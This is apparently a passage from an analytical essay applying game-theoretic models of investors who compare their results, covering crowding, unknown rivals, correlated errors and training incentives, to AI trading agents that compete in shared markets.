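| Effect on the return (α) | Position at θ = 0 | Position at θ = 0.5 | Increase from comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 times |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.67 times |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 3 times |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | −10 | changes direction |

Crowding reduces positions and weakens the effect of comparison. The original model breaks down as the competition weight approaches 1, but with crowding, positions approach a finite level at which the agents have driven the return to zero.

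When investment raises the return, comparing results and affecting the return strengthen each other's effect on investors' positions. In one of Bäuerle and Göll's examples, two investors would hold 0.75 and 1.5 if they neither compared results nor affected the return. Bäuerle and Göll's formula gives 1.23 and 1.93 if the investors only compare results, 1.64 and 3.82 if they only affect the return, and 4.48 and 7.59 if they do both.

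Positions become extremely large near a critical value of α, which is 0.5 in the table when θ is 0.5. Beyond that value, all investors in equilibrium bet on a fall and together push the return down. Agents that learn by trial and error probably wouldn't reach this equilibrium. In the table's last row, an agent's best response to an average position of p̄ is 1 + 1.1 × p̄. If all agents started at zero and repeatedly switched to their best response, their positions would go to 1, 2.1 and 3.31 and keep growing, never reaching the equilibrium of −10.

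Bäuerle and Göll also consider returns that don't rise in proportion to the average position. If the return rises more than proportionally, each investor wants an unlimited position and there is no equilibrium. If it rises less than proportionally, which better matches market data, each investor has a finite best position, but an equilibrium may still not exist.

Agents that trade only with one another can't all increase their holdings. In the earlier example, identical agents with a risk tolerance of 45 wanted $100 each of an asset with an expected return of 5 percent, and comparison at θ = 0.5 raised this to $200. If only $100 per agent exists, the price has to rise until the expected return falls to 2.5 percent, assuming volatility stays the same. Each agent then wants $100. Comparison would leave position sizes unchanged, but the agents would accept the same risk for half the expected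 return.

Other models in which trading sets prices also show why this assumption matters. *Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns* (2015) includes an example in which two highly competitive agents would both short an unlimited number of shares. The paper notes that this is possible only because the stock's price is fixed from outside and anyone can trade any quantity. In Marotta's model of competing fund managers, stronger incentives to beat a benchmark raise the price of the risky asset.

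### Unknown rivals

Each agent must anticipate its rivals' positions to reach the equilibrium. Anthropelos, Geng and Zariphopoulou (2020), in *Competition in fund management and forward relative performance criteria*, call it unrealistic to assume that a manager knows a competitor's strategy for the whole investment period, since even the competitor may not know it. They also object to fixing the market model in advance and giving all managers the same end date. In their alternative, two managers learn about the market and each other's strategy over time. Both must still receive the same information, a requirement that Anthropelos and colleagues call stringent and say future work should relax.

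Lacker and Zariphopoulou show that rivals affect an agent only through the group's average exposure, so an agent in a large group doesn't need to know any individual rival's beliefs or aims. With a competition weight of 0.5, an agent that misjudges the average position by $100 gets its own position wrong by only $50. Agents that regularly see the group's average result could correct such mistakes without knowing how many rivals they have.

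If agents can't predict the average at all, comparison may have no effect. Suppose an agent thinks its rivals are equally likely to hold $100 or −$100 each. The hedges against these two cases cancel out, so the agent does best with the position it would take alone. Its relative score still swings with its rivals' results, but it can't reduce those swings. The same applies to a language model that knows its score is relative but has no information about what its rivals are doing.

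Otherwise identical agents can behave differently if their end dates differ. In the constant-return example with a volatility of 15 percent, suppose two agents have the same estimate, uncertain by 10 percentage points, but one is evaluated in six months and the other in two years. Investing alone, the second would hold 35 percent less than the first because a wrong estimate would hurt it for longer. An observer might wrongly conclude that the second agent was more cautious or less well informed.

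### Rough updating and shared errors

The investors in Deng and colleagues' model know the rules that govern the hidden return and update their estimates of it exactly. In the model's linear market, they lower their estimates after an unexpected price rise. An AI agent that treats every price rise as good news would wrongly raise its estimate, even if its starting belief were accurate.

The investment model also gives each investor a separate belief, but copies of one AI model may all make the same error, and the errors of different models may not be independent either. If ten agents' errors had the correlation of about 0.48 found in Ross and colleagues' experiment, the average of their estimates would be only as reliable as that of about two independent agents.

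Relative scoring then amplifies any error left in the average, as in the hidden-return game. Counting each copy as a separate investor would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that the whole group takes a large wrong position.

### The case for keeping the model

Many of these objections concern assumptions that the central mechanism doesn't need, such as bell-curve returns, exact updating and accurate beliefs. Without them, an agent scored on its lead over the average can still reduce swings in its score by holding part of what the others hold.

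In *Expected Utility Maximization for Competitive Agents*, Göll (2023) generalizes the argument by extending the lone-investor method from the known-return game to markets with sudden price jumps or changing volatility, and to investors who weigh losses more heavily than gains. In Souganidis and Zariphopoulou's game, which allows a wide range of utilities, agents also offset their rivals' holdings, even where comparison doesn't increase total risk.

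The method works because agents that share a market can reproduce one another's investments. Specialized agents can't do this, nor can agents that have reached a position limit. A cap on an agent's own result also prevents it from matching its rivals, because its gains stop while theirs may continue. An agent can still match its rivals' gains and losses if the cap applies only to its lead over them.

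Göll also finds that without price impact, the Nash equilibrium is a Pareto optimum, meaning that no agent can do better without making another worse off. Competing agents would therefore have no shared interest in agreeing to smaller positions, even though their owners might prefer smaller positions. With crowding, they do have a shared interest, as in the two-agent example without comparison, where both could earn more by jointly cutting their investment from $67 to $50.

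The model should therefore apply best to AI traders that share one large market, have room to increase their positions, can predict the group's average holding, and are rewarded for their lead but penalized for swings in it. If such agents are identical and the penalty acts like a fixed risk tolerance, raising the competition weight from 0 to 0.5 should double their positions. Training on that reward would favor the larger positions even if the agents had no human emotions or concern for status.
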